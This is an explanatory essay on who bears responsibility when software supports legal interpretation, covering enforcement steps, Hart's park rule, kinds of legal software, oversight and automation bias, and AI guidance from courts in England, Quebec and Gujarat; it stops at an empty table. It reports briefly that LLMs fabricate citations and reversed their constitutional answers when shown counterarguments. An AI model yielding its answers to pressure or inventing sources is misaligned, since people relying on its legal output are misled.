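# Human responsibility for interpretation when software supports legal and other high-stakes analysis

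## What interpretation is and where software enters the analysis

Legal interpretation is the work of deciding what a legal text or norm means. Judges do it when they rule on a disputed word in a statute. So do lawyers who advise clients, officials who grant or refuse benefits, and an army's legal advisers. Legal characterisation is the closely related work of deciding whether particular facts fall under a norm, for example whether a web page is "misleading" or a driver was negligent. Many organisations that do this work now use software for parts of it. A court may consult a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, and a law firm may use another to sort a million emails by relevance. Most of this is decision support, meaning software whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes. Much of the argument about responsibility is about how much that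 person actually decides.

Lawyers use "interpretation" in a wide and a narrow sense. In *Legal interpretation and AI*, Janeček and Sartor (2026) define the wide sense as any attempt to determine the meaning of a legal text. The narrow sense covers only attempts that start from doubt about that meaning, following the old maxim that a clear text needs no interpretation. The wide sense is more useful here because a program can fix the meaning of a word where nobody had noticed a doubt.

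*Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) separates legal tasks, such as reviewing documents or finding precedents, from legal judgments, such as determining that someone is liable. This division is helpful but coarse. The paper counts drafting judicial opinions as a task, although a draft opinion already contains a view of what the law means and how it applies. Dividing the work into five steps makes it easier to see where a judgment enters.

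### Five steps and a countdown timer

Suppose a consumer regulator runs a program that visits online shops. One shop, which sells lamps, displays a countdown clock beside the words "40% off, ends tonight".

1. Collecting material: the program saves the page, with the time of each visit.
2. Detecting a pattern: a classifier marks the page as one with a countdown timer attached to a discount.
3. Finding facts: an officer establishes whether the offer really ends, by looking at the page after midnight and on later days, and perhaps by requiring the shop to hand over its price records.
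4. Legal characterisation: someone decides whether the timer is "misleading" within the meaning of consumer law.
5. Deciding what to do: someone chooses between a warning and a fine, or drops the matter.

Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, describe a similar sequence in real enforcement, based on interviews with nine practitioners in and around European regulators. Software was concentrated in the early stages.

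The first three steps have answers that someone can check. The program either saved the page or it didn't, and anyone can see whether the screenshot shows a clock. There is a record of whether the lamps still cost 40% less the next morning, even if the shop holds it and the officer has to compel its production. Two competent people who disagree at these steps can usually name the evidence that would settle the matter.

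At the fourth step, they may agree on every fact and still disagree. British law judges a misleading practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, and someone has to decide who that consumer is and how seriously she would take a timer on a lamp shop's website. The fifth step requires value judgements about how much harm the timer did, whether a small trader deserves a chance to put it right, and what other shops would learn from a fine. Past cases and written policy give reasons that narrow the choices at both steps, sometimes to a single defensible answer, but nobody can look that answer up as they could look up yesterday's price.

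A recent British case illustrates the steps. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national consumer regulator, began investigating the mattress seller Emma Sleep in 2022 and took it to court in 2024. According to *UK consumer law revolution* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, Emma ran headline discounts every day from 13 January to 31 October 2022 and again from 1 December 2022 to 2 March 2024, with countdown timers beside them. The site presented each offer as limited in time, but none was. Those are findings of fact, and given the dates, the characterisation was not hard. The CMA (2026) announced in May that the company had admitted breaking consumer law and had given binding undertakings, which a High Court order of 22 May made enforceable.

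One of those undertakings also shows that fact and law are harder to separate than a numbered list suggests. Emma may not advertise a "limited time" sale where "substantially similar" deals continue after the deadline. Suppose the lamp shop's 40% discount does end at midnight, and a 38% discount starts one minute later. The prices are facts, but whether the second offer counts as the same one depends on the norm's purpose. An officer at step three therefore needs some idea of what the law means to know which facts to look for, and so did whoever told the classifier at step two what to detect.

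Who takes the last two steps, characterisation and sanction, also matters. The CMA brought the Emma case under older powers, which required it to go to court. Since April 2025 the CMA, which also runs the search, has been able to take both steps itself, by deciding that a business has broken consumer law and fining it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Rules, standards and open texture

How much judgement the fourth step requires depends partly on how the lawmaker wrote the norm. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, fixes its test in advance. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to work out the test in context. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing, since a rule receives its content before people act and a standard receives it afterwards, from whoever applies it. Rules are easier to apply and to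 predict, but they prohibit some conduct that they should allow, such as driving at 55 km/h on an empty road at noon, and allow some that they should prohibit, such as driving at 48 km/h in thick fog.

Consumer law mixes rules and standards. The British regulations of 2008, since replaced, had a general ban on misleading actions, which is a standard. DLA Piper's *CMA secures undertakings from Wowcher in dark patterns investigation* explains that a trader was also automatically in breach if, to rush the buyer, they falsely stated that a product was available only for a very limited time. This specific prohibition is much closer to a rule, although the meaning of "very limited" is still open to argument.

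The second half of the Emma case was in effect a dispute about turning a standard into a rule. The CMA objected to Emma's "was £100, now £50" prices and asked the High Court to order the company to sell no more than two items at the discounted price for every one sold at full price, subject to some safety valves. A program with access to the sales records could apply that test unaided. On 30 July 2026 Mr Justice Richards declined to impose it. Monckton Chambers' *Monckton Counsel act for CMA and Emma in Part 8 proceedings* (2026), a note from the chambers whose barristers appeared on both sides, reports his reasoning that low sales at full price did not on their own show that the prices were generally misleading, and that the kind of product Emma sold and whether the company believed its full prices were realistic were also relevant. The sales figures were evidence, but someone still had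 to judge whether the prices were misleading.

Even a well-drafted rule leaves some cases unsettled. The standard example comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), who imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. On Hart's account, general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which grows as people invent new things. He later called this feature of legal language open texture. Logic can establish that the rule forbids a thing if it is a vehicle, but not whether it is a vehicle. Facts do not come already classified in legal terms, and so, Hart wrote, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

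An electric scooter has wheels and a motor and carries a person, so in ordinary speech it is probably a vehicle. Janeček and Sartor classify that as the plain reading; excluding e-scooters would narrow the rule, and including a child's unpowered kick-scooter would stretch it. The purpose of the ban may support a different reading. A nearly silent scooter does little harm if the council wanted quiet, but if it wanted to keep walkers safe, a scooter weaving along a footpath may be worse than a gardener's van at walking pace. Examining the scooter further will not settle which purpose counts.

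Hart's American opponent Lon Fuller thought that even the core was uncertain. His example was a military truck, in perfect working order, mounted in the park as a war memorial. Anyone would call the truck a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the ban should keep it out. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller had little objection to the penumbra but denied that language alone could settle the clear cases. If Hart is right, settled meaning can decide a large share of cases, and the difficulty is noticing the ones it can't. On Fuller's view, any case might require considering the rule's purpose, and nobody could draw up a permanent list of easy cases for a machine to handle.

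### What the software puts in front of the analyst

Software supports this work in very different ways, and the differences matter more than whether a vendor calls the product "AI". Most of the software that courts, firms and agencies use falls into four categories.

The oldest approach is to encode rules. A person translates a legal text into conditions that a computer can execute, and the analyst sees a series of questions followed by a conclusion. The classic example is a 1986 program that expressed the British Nationality Act 1981 as logical rules and inferred from a person's circumstances whether he or she was a citizen. Janeček and Sartor use the park example to show where the interpreting happens. Suppose the program contains only the rule that x is prohibited if x is a vehicle. When John arrives with a racing bike, he has to tell the program whether his bike is a vehicle, so he does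 the interpreting. If the engineer adds a second rule that a bicycle is a vehicle, John only has to say whether he has a bicycle. The engineer has then decided the question in advance for everybody, including Tom, a small boy with a child's bike whom a park officer would have let in.

In Kaplow's terms, the encoding has turned something like a standard into a rule. A regulator's engineer might define a timer as misleading if the same price is still on offer 24 hours after it reaches zero. The program will apply that rule consistently, so it will not flag a shop that raises its price by a penny. In a chapter of Santin, Fidelangeli and Contissa's *A computational approach to VAT case law* (2025), Federico Galli and Giuseppe Contissa point out that the strictness of such a condition is a legal choice as well as a technical one, because a stricter condition catches more guilty firms but also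 flags more innocent ones.

Document-ranking programs order cases, emails or web pages by their estimated relevance to a query. The analyst reads from the top, so the order affects what they read, even though the list contains no statements about the law. A document can match the wording of a query without being legally relevant. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of a case whose text closely matches a query although a later decision has overruled it. Ranking and classifying programs also often learn from examples labelled by people, whose judgements are not visible in the labels. For example, someone had to decide whether each sentence in a judgment stated a binding principle or only recited the background. Galli and Contissa note that experts disagree about this even with detailed instructions.

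A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a future event is, such as rearrest. The decision-maker sees it beside the file, often with a label like "high". Our regulator might have one for the chance that a flagged shop will ignore a warning. The program calculates the score from the outcomes of similar past cases, so the score describes a group. Whether a 30% chance justifies fining the shop without a warning first is a question of fairness and priorities, which the calculation cannot settle. Programs that predict how a court will rule are similar. Galli and Contissa object to treating such predictions as the law itself, because a model trained on labels from people who read a statute strictly will keep predicting strict outcomes even where the courts are divided.

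Large language models (LLMs) are trained on large amounts of text and give the analyst prose in reply to a prompt. A model used alone continues the prompt with statistically likely text, based on patterns in its training data. A system with retrieval first fetches passages from a chosen collection, such as a database of judgments, and adds them to the prompt. The answer can then draw on those passages, and the reader can compare it with them. Retrieval helps with recent or obscure law, but it relies on a document ranker and so brings in the weaknesses of document ranking. With or without retrieval, the model may produce a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist.

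An LLM differs from the other three kinds because its output can look like the product of any of the five steps. Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking whether the park rule covers bicycles. It replied that the rule often does but not always, went through several purposes the ban might have, and offered one reading as the safest and another as the likelier intent. The answer is decent, but the difficulty for Janeček and Sartor is that there is no agreed truth to check it against. An LLM's output can also favor one side without any sign that it does. Galli and Contissa recount an experiment in which Andrew Coan and Harry Surden asked whether the US Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes, would stop a state governor from moving into someone's house. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude answered yes, based on the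 amendment's purpose. A lawyer who asked only one of them might not have noticed that the answer depended on a choice of interpretive method.

### Oversight and the senses of responsibility

In each of these arrangements, a person usually has to act on the output before it affects anyone. Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, override or stop a system, where to override is to depart from what the software recommends. An officer at our regulator has only formal oversight if she has an "approve" button but no access to the saved pages, or if she has forty flagged shops to clear before lunch. Even with time and access, she may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, she may see "misleading countdown timer: 94%" on the screen and accept it without checking what the timer was counting.

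Suppose the lamp shop's clock was counting down to the last dispatch of the day, showing buyers how long they had to order for next-day delivery. The discount ran all month, as the small print said. The regulator still fines the shop and publishes the decision, and customers leave. Who is responsible? "Responsible" has at least three meanings here.

Anyone or anything that contributed to the error is a cause of it. The classifier contributed because its training data treated every clock near a price as a sales timer. The engineer who chose the data, the officer who approved the flag, and perhaps the manager who set her quota also contributed. Being answerable means having to give the shop, a superior or a court the reasons for the decision, and to defend or withdraw them. The officer and the head of the agency are answerable, whether or not either had heard of the training data. This sense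 of responsibility is the closest to Hart's remark about deciding. Legal liability is exposure to a legal consequence, such as an order to repay the fine or compensate the shop, and it depends on local law. The agency may be liable even if no individual in it was careless. The software supplier, whose mistake led to the error, may owe the shop nothing and may have limited by contract what it owes the agency.

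A program can cause harm, but at present answerability and liability fall on people and organisations. A harm can have many causes even though nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. An agency can narrow this gap in advance by naming the person who must give the reasons and making sure she has the saved pages, the time to read them and the authority to reject the software's flag.

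## Arguments for and against leaving interpretation to people

An agency can make an officer responsible for its decisions and still leave most of the interpretation to software. People object to this arrangement for different reasons, which support different conclusions. Some would never use a program to determine whether a norm covers a case, while others would allow it if someone with the right authority had checked the result.

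### Where the judgement goes

In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) propose a "law of conservation of judgment": when a judge consults an LLM, the moral and political choices in the case remain, but someone makes them at another stage. People often make these choices without noticing, for example by picking the model, wording the question or telling the model which method of interpretation to follow. Coan and Surden therefore argue that it misunderstands the task to hope that a program working from the text and past cases might interpret a constitution without politics. That hope usually begins with distrust of judges, who might read their own politics into the constitution.

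They tried this on two cases that had divided the US Supreme Court, one about abortion and one about affirmative action in university admissions. When the professors specified no method, ChatGPT and Claude both followed the existing precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. The professors then told the models to decide as originalists, who give the Constitution the meaning it had when it was adopted, and both models overruled those precedents. The instruction had determined the outcome, and American constitutional lawyers disagree about whether to be originalists.

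Both models also reversed their answers when Coan and Surden presented standard counterarguments. This weakness may be temporary, since the models date from 2024. But a better model's answers would still depend on its instructions, since a model that ignored a judge's instruction to apply originalism would be a worse tool. The judge would still have to decide whether to give that instruction.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, extend the point to ordinary meaning, the test by which many US courts ask what a text would mean to an ordinary speaker. Some judges, most prominently Kevin Newsom, have proposed consulting LLMs about it because they think a model trained on so much everyday language leaves less room for a judge's own preferences. Pruss and Allen expect it to leave more room, and predict that "LLM shopping" will become the new dictionary shopping. A judge using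 a dictionary chooses only the dictionary and the definition, while one using an LLM chooses the model, the wording of the prompt, and how much of the case to describe, and may get a different answer if she asks again.

These choices rest on an older one about which context counts. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of" sex protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Gorsuch, for the majority, and Justice Alito, in dissent, both claimed to apply the ordinary meaning of the words. Alito thought it important that hardly anyone in 1964 would have read them as protecting these employees. Gorsuch thought that the limits of the drafters' imagination were no reason to ignore what they had written. A survey, or an LLM used in place of one, might establish what people in 1964 would have said, but the two justices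 disagreed about whether that matters.

Pruss and Allen accept that if every judge used the same prompt with the same model, individual quirks would have less effect. But they think the bias would then come from elsewhere, such as the developers' design decisions, where a judge is less likely to notice it.

The argument is persuasive for questions on which values or methods compete, and most of its examples are of this kind. But "conservation" seems overstated as a general law. Nobody has a way to measure judgement, and the number of judgements can fall. When an engineer decides that a bicycle is a vehicle, her one decision replaces thousands by park officers, though it applies to far more cases than any of theirs did. The argument also doesn't show that people should do the interpreting. Coan and Surden say they are not arguing against AI in legal decisions, because human judges have biases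 too and the choice "is always comparative". The argument does show that a regulator can't claim to have chosen nothing by leaving the meaning of "misleading" to the software.

### Policy made in code

Whether moving a judgement does harm depends on who ends up making it. Citron pointed out in *Technological Due Process* (2008), long before LLMs, that in government systems this is often a programmer.

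*Technological Due Process* starts from two kinds of procedure in American administrative law. When an agency makes a general rule, it normally does so in public, and anyone may take part. If it decides against one person, it has to give that person notice and a chance to be heard. In the paper's account, each procedure makes up for what the other lacks, and both depend on clearly stated reasons.

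Citron also argues that programmers inevitably alter a statute's rule when they translate it into code, because statutes leave gaps and code needs an instruction for every case. The altered rule then determines real cases, although the public has had no chance to comment on it. A hearing is little help, because the person affected can't see how far the code departs from the statute, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. If Citron is correct, the programmer has made policy and bypassed both public comment and the hearing.

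Suppose a statute reduces housing benefit for anyone who "lives with a partner". The programmer needs a test for this and picks two adults at one address for more than 90 days. That test also covers landlords with lodgers and sisters who share a flat. They would have objected if the ministry had proposed it as a regulation, but they don't hear about it when it takes effect as a line of code.

"Inevitably" is too strong for some provisions, such as a pension age of 66, which goes into code unchanged. Benefit officers also had habits and rules of thumb before they had computers, and nobody published those either. An auditor could at least read a coded test, and Citron's own remedy relies on this. She proposes an "inquisitorial" model of quality control, in which officials look for errors themselves instead of waiting for claimants to prove them, along with ways of making the embedded rules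 more transparent and accurate. Her argument therefore supports publishing and testing coded interpretations more than it supports keeping computers away from the law.

That remedy is harder to apply to an LLM, which has no line of code defining "partner". An agency can publish its prompt, but not how the model will interpret the word for the next unusual household. Leaving an official with the final say may not help much. Citron argued that decision support systems quickly become decision-making systems, according to an account of the article from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

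### Reasons that someone stands behind

Another argument for leaving interpretation to people is that whoever exercises power over others owes them reasons and must answer for those reasons. On this view, a person must decide because software can't answer for anything.

Being answerable takes more than giving an explanation. When an officer fines the lamp shop and tells the owner why, she also commits to treating the next shop with the same clock the same way, or explaining the difference. Although an LLM could write a clearer letter than hers, the owner can't rely on an explanation that changes at the first objection, as the ones in Coan and Surden's test did, and no court or superior can call the model in to defend it.

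Pruss and Allen make a version of this argument about judges. During a hearing in *Facebook v. Duguid*, a case decided in 2021, Chief Justice John Roberts wondered aloud whether the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Pruss and Allen argue that even if an LLM could predict the result of such a poll perfectly, a judge who handed her decision to it would violate her duty to decide the case, just as she would by flipping a coin, which is also free of her biases. The US Constitution gives cases to judges, and what most people think about a particular dispute is not the law. Pruss and Allen would tolerate an LLM's account of the word "vehicle" as flawed evidence, comparable to a dictionary, but would never ask it whether a parent who brought a stroller into the park broke a rule against vehicles.

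One objection is that judges' stated reasons are often not their real ones. Coan and Surden accept that a judge's true motives for a decision can be unclear even to the judge. But a written reason constrains its author whether or not she is sincere. If she can find no lawful argument for the result she wants, she has to give up that result, and if she publishes a bad argument, the losing party can attack it on appeal.

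A stronger objection is that organisations routinely make one person answer for decisions that others worked out. A minister answers for thousands of decisions she never saw, and a judge may sign paragraphs that a clerk drafted. If that is acceptable, the person who answers must be able to explain and withdraw a decision, but need not have worked out the interpretation herself. It is harder to say how much she must understand. The officer can defend a fine if she has looked at the page and can say why the clock misleads. If all she has is a score of 94%, she can only report what the software produced. The argument therefore seems to justify requiring more than a signature but less than a fresh decision. The person who answers would have to rebuild the reasoning from the evidence before the fine goes out.

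### The comparison with real judges

The best-known case against leaving interpretation to people is *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who called it "more futurism than law as such". The paper imagines software taking on increasingly responsible jobs in court. It first translates for witnesses, then writes briefs for lawyers, then serves as a judge's staff attorney, initially writing up the result the judge has chosen and later proposing the result. Finally, it becomes the judge. Volokh would in principle accept a program as a judge if it regularly wrote more persuasive opinions than human judges and its operators could protect it against hacking, even though no human judgement would lie behind the opinions. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes him telling an audience at Stanford that it becomes hard to justify preferring judges who demonstrably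 turn out "a worse work product".

Volokh's test judges legal opinions by how persuasive they are rather than whether they are correct. That makes sense for legal questions with no agreed answer. But people sit on the panel that picks the winning opinion, so the result still depends on human judgement about what counts as good legal reasoning, much as Coan and Surden would predict. The panel may also reward a well-written opinion that leaves out an awkward fact. Even so, anyone who would still prefer the human judge after she has lost the contest has the uncomfortable burden of naming something she provides other than quality.

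Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, compares LLMs with people in his lecture *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026). He accepts that LLMs are prone to bias, but says humans are too, both consciously and unconsciously. He argues that the legal system already tolerates deficiencies in people and should be wary of "illogically holding AI to a different standard". He calls the usual complaint about fabricated citations "entirely flawed", because a lawyer who puts false material before a court deserves the sanction whether it came from a trainee or an LLM.

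In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, an April lecture to Scottish judges, Vos (2026) expects dedicated programs to decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges", at first only where the parties agree. One candidate is assessing personal injury damages, where a program could draw on every relevant recent judgment. People already accept something similar in commerce. Vos cites a figure of 60 million eBay disputes a year, 90% of which end without human intervention.

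The demand for a fair comparison is sound, since many of Pruss and Allen's own examples of hidden choice involve human judges. One is the Florida judge who struck down a mask mandate on public transport in 2022 by choosing between two dictionary senses of "sanitation". A consumer regulator should compare its software with an officer who has forty flagged shops to clear before lunch, not with an ideal officer who has all week. The comparison should also include delay. *What a Difference a Year Makes* (Vos, 2025) compares a machine's decision in minutes with a wait for a court that might be more like two years. But a fair comparison needs results for both software and people, and Vos concedes that most countries have neither built the necessary dedicated models nor tested them for reliability and bias, so his claim about routine cases is still a prediction.

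Consistency is a second argument against leaving interpretation to people. In Vos's account, the rule of law includes a predictable legal system that applies equally to all. Two shops with identical clocks ought to get the same answer whichever officer handles the case. If they don't, one of them has a grievance, even if each answer was defensible. Coded rules provide this consistency well, but LLMs are less reliable. Coan and Surden warn that the same model may answer the same question differently on different occasions.

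Consistency is less valuable when the interpretation is wrong, because a program applies the same mistake to everyone, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with an unlawful way of calculating welfare debts. But a uniform error leaves a pattern that people can find, and one correction fixes every later case, whereas people may never notice the small errors of a hundred officers. Some variation between officials isn't error. The park officer who would have let Tom through with his child's bike had recognized that the ban's purpose didn't apply to him. It's unclear how much of the variation is justified in this way and how much is noise, and the proportion probably differs between parking fines and asylum claims.

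### Ability or legitimacy

A thought experiment in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot* (Kerr and Mathen, 2014) helps to clarify the remaining disagreement. People discover that the Chief Justice of the United States is a machine, but the text of his opinions stays the same. Someone who still sees nothing wrong with the opinions believes that only ability matters in a judge, while anyone who now objects to them must believe that a judge also needs something else, such as the right to decide.

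Defenders of human judging often make both kinds of claim together. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports a June 2026 article in which Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, makes a claim about ability. He wrote that software cannot empathise with people and "their failings and their follies", and that judging depends partly on moral and emotional response. Vos has similarly said that machines will "arguably" never fully mimic human empathy and insight. He is wise to say "arguably", because claims about what software will never do have often proved wrong, and anyone who rests the whole case for human judges on one may have to abandon it. Empathy also matters more in some cases than in others, since it bears on whether to believe a frightened witness but hardly at all on a share valuation.

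Sumption also thinks that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine. This is a prediction about public attitudes, which can change. Vos reports that younger people don't share their elders' hostility to machine decisions, and he expects litigants to gain confidence once the decisions have proved reliable. Acceptance is also not the same as legitimacy, since people have tolerated many courts that had no right to their obedience.

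The claim about legitimacy is that some decisions belong to a human judge however good the alternative becomes. Vos argues that the government may use AI to set your pension, but a final judgment is your last chance to challenge what the government did. He concludes that citizens should give up a human decision only with their fully informed consent, and only after a careful debate and a change in the law. He also thinks that final appeals about basic rights will surely still need human judges. Better software wouldn't weaken this argument or Pruss and Allen's point about a judge's duty to decide, because neither depends on how accurate the software is.

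If a statute and informed consent can make a machine's decision legitimate, then legitimacy comes from authorisation rather than from the judge being human. People hold judicial authority because constitutions have given it to them, and a legislature could in principle give some of it to a machine. Someone who believes that no one should go to prison on a program's decision, even if the defendant consented, needs a further argument, perhaps about what it means for a community to condemn one of its members.

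Consent has practical limits too. Vos expects agreement to machine decisions to become "automatic", because they will be far quicker and cheaper. A claimant who needs the money has little choice if the alternative to an answer today is a two-year wait for a judge. An interpretation can also affect people who never agreed to anything. When a court decides what "misleading" means, its decision applies to every shop in the country. Private arbitration avoids that difficulty, which is one reason it is a natural place to start. The American Arbitration Association now offers an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. Vos notes that a human arbitrator still reviews each draft award.

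### Blame without control

If a person remains in charge, it ought to be clear who is responsible when a decision goes wrong. Two well-known arguments suggest otherwise.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that we can ordinarily blame someone for what a machine does only if she had some control over it and could predict how it would behave. When a machine learns, its behaviour depends on what it has learned from data or experience. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can foresee that behaviour, so neither meets the conditions for blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

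The conclusion seems too sweeping for decision support. The engineer who trained the regulator's classifier couldn't have predicted that it would mistake this shop's dispatch clock for a sales timer. But she and the agency both knew that it would make mistakes, and probably roughly how many. Someone who knows that one in fifty outputs is wrong and acts on them unchecked has made a choice that people can blame her for. People are therefore responsible for the decision to run the system that way, even if no one is responsible for the individual mistake.

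Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a different failure, in which people do assign blame, but to the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame in the same way, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who normally relied on it, suddenly had to fly by hand. Much of the public account focused on their mistakes.

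Judges could end up in the same position. Vos says he finds it hardest to draw the line between decisions a machine makes and decisions it assists, because the machine can give advice much faster than a judge can check it. He says that pressure of time and money will inevitably lead a judge given 1,000 machine recommendations to approve them, yet guidance in many countries makes the judge personally responsible for every one. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examines what judges would have to do as the human overseers of high-risk decision support in the EU and concludes that the task is too big for them alone.

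The usual reply is that lawmakers and organisations can assign duties in advance, so responsibility does not depend on finding someone at fault. Employers are already liable for their employees' negligence even when they have done nothing wrong themselves. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which Vos chairs, published a legal statement on how English private law deals with harm caused by AI. It covers the liability of developers and others in the supply chain, people who use the models, and professionals who fail to use AI when their clients' interests require it. The taskforce considers that a business whose chatbot gives consumers false information is likely to be liable for the resulting harm. The statement doesn't bind any court, but suppliers and customers can use it to negotiate liability before any harm occurs.

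This works well for compensation, which requires someone to pay but not someone at fault. It works less well for blame. An agency can write into an officer's job description that she is responsible for every approved flag, but that does not make her culpable for a defect she could not have seen. If the agency gives her the duty without the time and records to carry it out, she takes the blame for failures she had little control over, as Elish describes. Each party's duties have to match what it controls. The supplier can answer for the training data and for disclosing known weaknesses, the agency for choosing the product and setting the caseload, and the officer for what she was able to check.

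### What a review is worth

Whether a reviewer's check is worth its cost depends partly on how many errors she catches. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the software's outputs contain errors, each error costs 50,000, and reviewing one output costs 300. Without review, the expected loss is 1,000 per output. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors saves 600 per output, which is more than the review costs. One who catches 20% saves only 200, so the agency would do better without her review. The break-even catch rate is 30%. Finding out how often real reviewers catch errors requires experiments.

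The figure of 50,000 looks like a measurement, but somebody had to choose it. What does it cost to fine an honest lamp shop? The fine itself is easy to count. The customers who leave are harder, and it's not obvious how to price the owner's shame at appearing on a public list of cheats. The opposite error, leaving a misleading timer in place, might cost ten thousand buyers a few pounds each. Treating the two errors as equally bad is a moral position, and so is treating them as unequal. The choice can reverse the result:

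| Cost assigned to one error | Net result per output, reviewer catches 60% | Net result per output, reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | loses 60 | loses 220 |
| 50,000 | gains 300 | loses 100 |
| 100,000 | gains 900 | gains 100 |

The result also depends on whose costs the agency counts. The agency pays the 300, but the shop bears most of the 50,000 loss, so an agency that looked only at its own budget might conclude that no reviewer was worth hiring.

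The calculation so far assumes that reviewers never introduce errors. Suppose the reviewer who catches 60% of errors also overturns 1% of the correct outputs, and each of those mistakes also costs 50,000. That adds a loss of 490 per output, which turns her net gain of 300 into a net loss of 190. Critics who say that people are inconsistent therefore have a point, which is easy to miss when everyone thinks of review as a safety measure.

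Finding and repairing a system's faults may be better than reviewing its outputs one at a time. US courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing the benefit of an extra safeguard against its cost, a test set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Citron argues that the test suits automation badly, because working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost while the benefit accumulates over all the decisions that it corrects. Suppose an expert would charge 400,000 to find out why the classifier mistakes dispatch clocks for sales timers. No court would order that investigation in a single shop's case with 50,000 at stake. But if the fault causes half of all the errors, repairing it saves 500 per output, which covers the expert's fee after 800 outputs.

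The 2% error rate also needs scrutiny. An agency can count mistakes of fact, but to count mistakes of legal characterisation it needs a person to write a list of right answers. If the regulator's list comes from one senior officer's view of which timers are misleading, a 2% error rate means that the software's answers differ from hers in one case out of fifty.

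## What courts and professional rules require of judges and lawyers

Judges sign their judgments and lawyers sign their court filings, so a named person was already responsible for each piece of work before LLMs existed. Courts that have issued rules on AI build on this by holding the signer fully responsible for anything the software contributed. The rules differ much more on what the signer may ask the software to do and how closely she must check the result. Most of them concern generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images or sound. LLMs are the main example.

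### England and Wales, Quebec and Gujarat

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. It lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI, but judges must still read the underlying documents. It advises against using AI for legal research, because chatbots are a poor way to find law that judges can't verify independently, though they may remind judges of material they would recognise as correct. It also advises against using chatbots for legal analysis. Judges generally don't have to disclose how they prepared a judgment.

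A year later, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) added principles for choosing, testing and supervising the tools. Legal Cheek reports that, under the statement, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or "displace" a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work.

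Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the statement. In 2023, when he was a Lord Justice of Appeal, he said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the resulting paragraph in a judgment. Legal Cheek quotes him as taking "full personal responsibility" and explaining that the software had only done a task he was about to do himself and whose answer he knew. If the paragraph stated settled law much as he would have, it probably didn't displace his reasoning. But his justification depends on his expertise. A judge who knew the area less well might think a fluent paragraph was what she would have written, simply because she had just read it.

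On 31 August 2026, the heads of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed joint guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. These advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or drafting the reasons for a decision. They also rule out using it for the "qualification" of facts, the French term for legal characterisation. Under strict conditions, a judge may consider using generative AI for a few supporting tasks, such as a chronology of facts that she has already identified or a strictly descriptive summary.

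The courts issued the guidelines as recommendations, although news reports tend to present them as a ban. Most of the uses they reject appear under the heading "not recommended". One passage, however, is mandatory and bars judges from using AI where its purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or their relevance, or formulate reasons. The confidentiality conditions also restrict much of what the guidelines allow. Judges may not enter confidential or identifiable information, and most testimony identifies somebody, so a judge would have to remove the names before asking for a summary.

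The Gujarat High Court in India published a policy on AI in April 2026 that makes any violation misconduct (Prasad, 2026, *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*). The full text, which TaxGuru reproduces, prohibits using AI "directly or indirectly" for judicial reasoning, applying the law or weighing arguments. But it permits AI for "statutory interpretation" as part of legal research, and for a structural outline of a judgment that the judge then rewrites.

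These provisions are hard to reconcile. Suppose a judge asks an approved research tool whether "vehicle" in a park by-law covers an electric scooter, checks the cases it cites and adopts its reading. She has done permitted research, but the software has indirectly influenced how she applied the law. The prohibitions override the rest of the policy, so read literally, the permission for research might cover almost nothing. The High Court presumably meant that software may suggest readings and the judge must choose among them. Judges have to work this out themselves and face disciplinary proceedings if they get it wrong.

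| Use of AI by a judge | England and Wales | Quebec | Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
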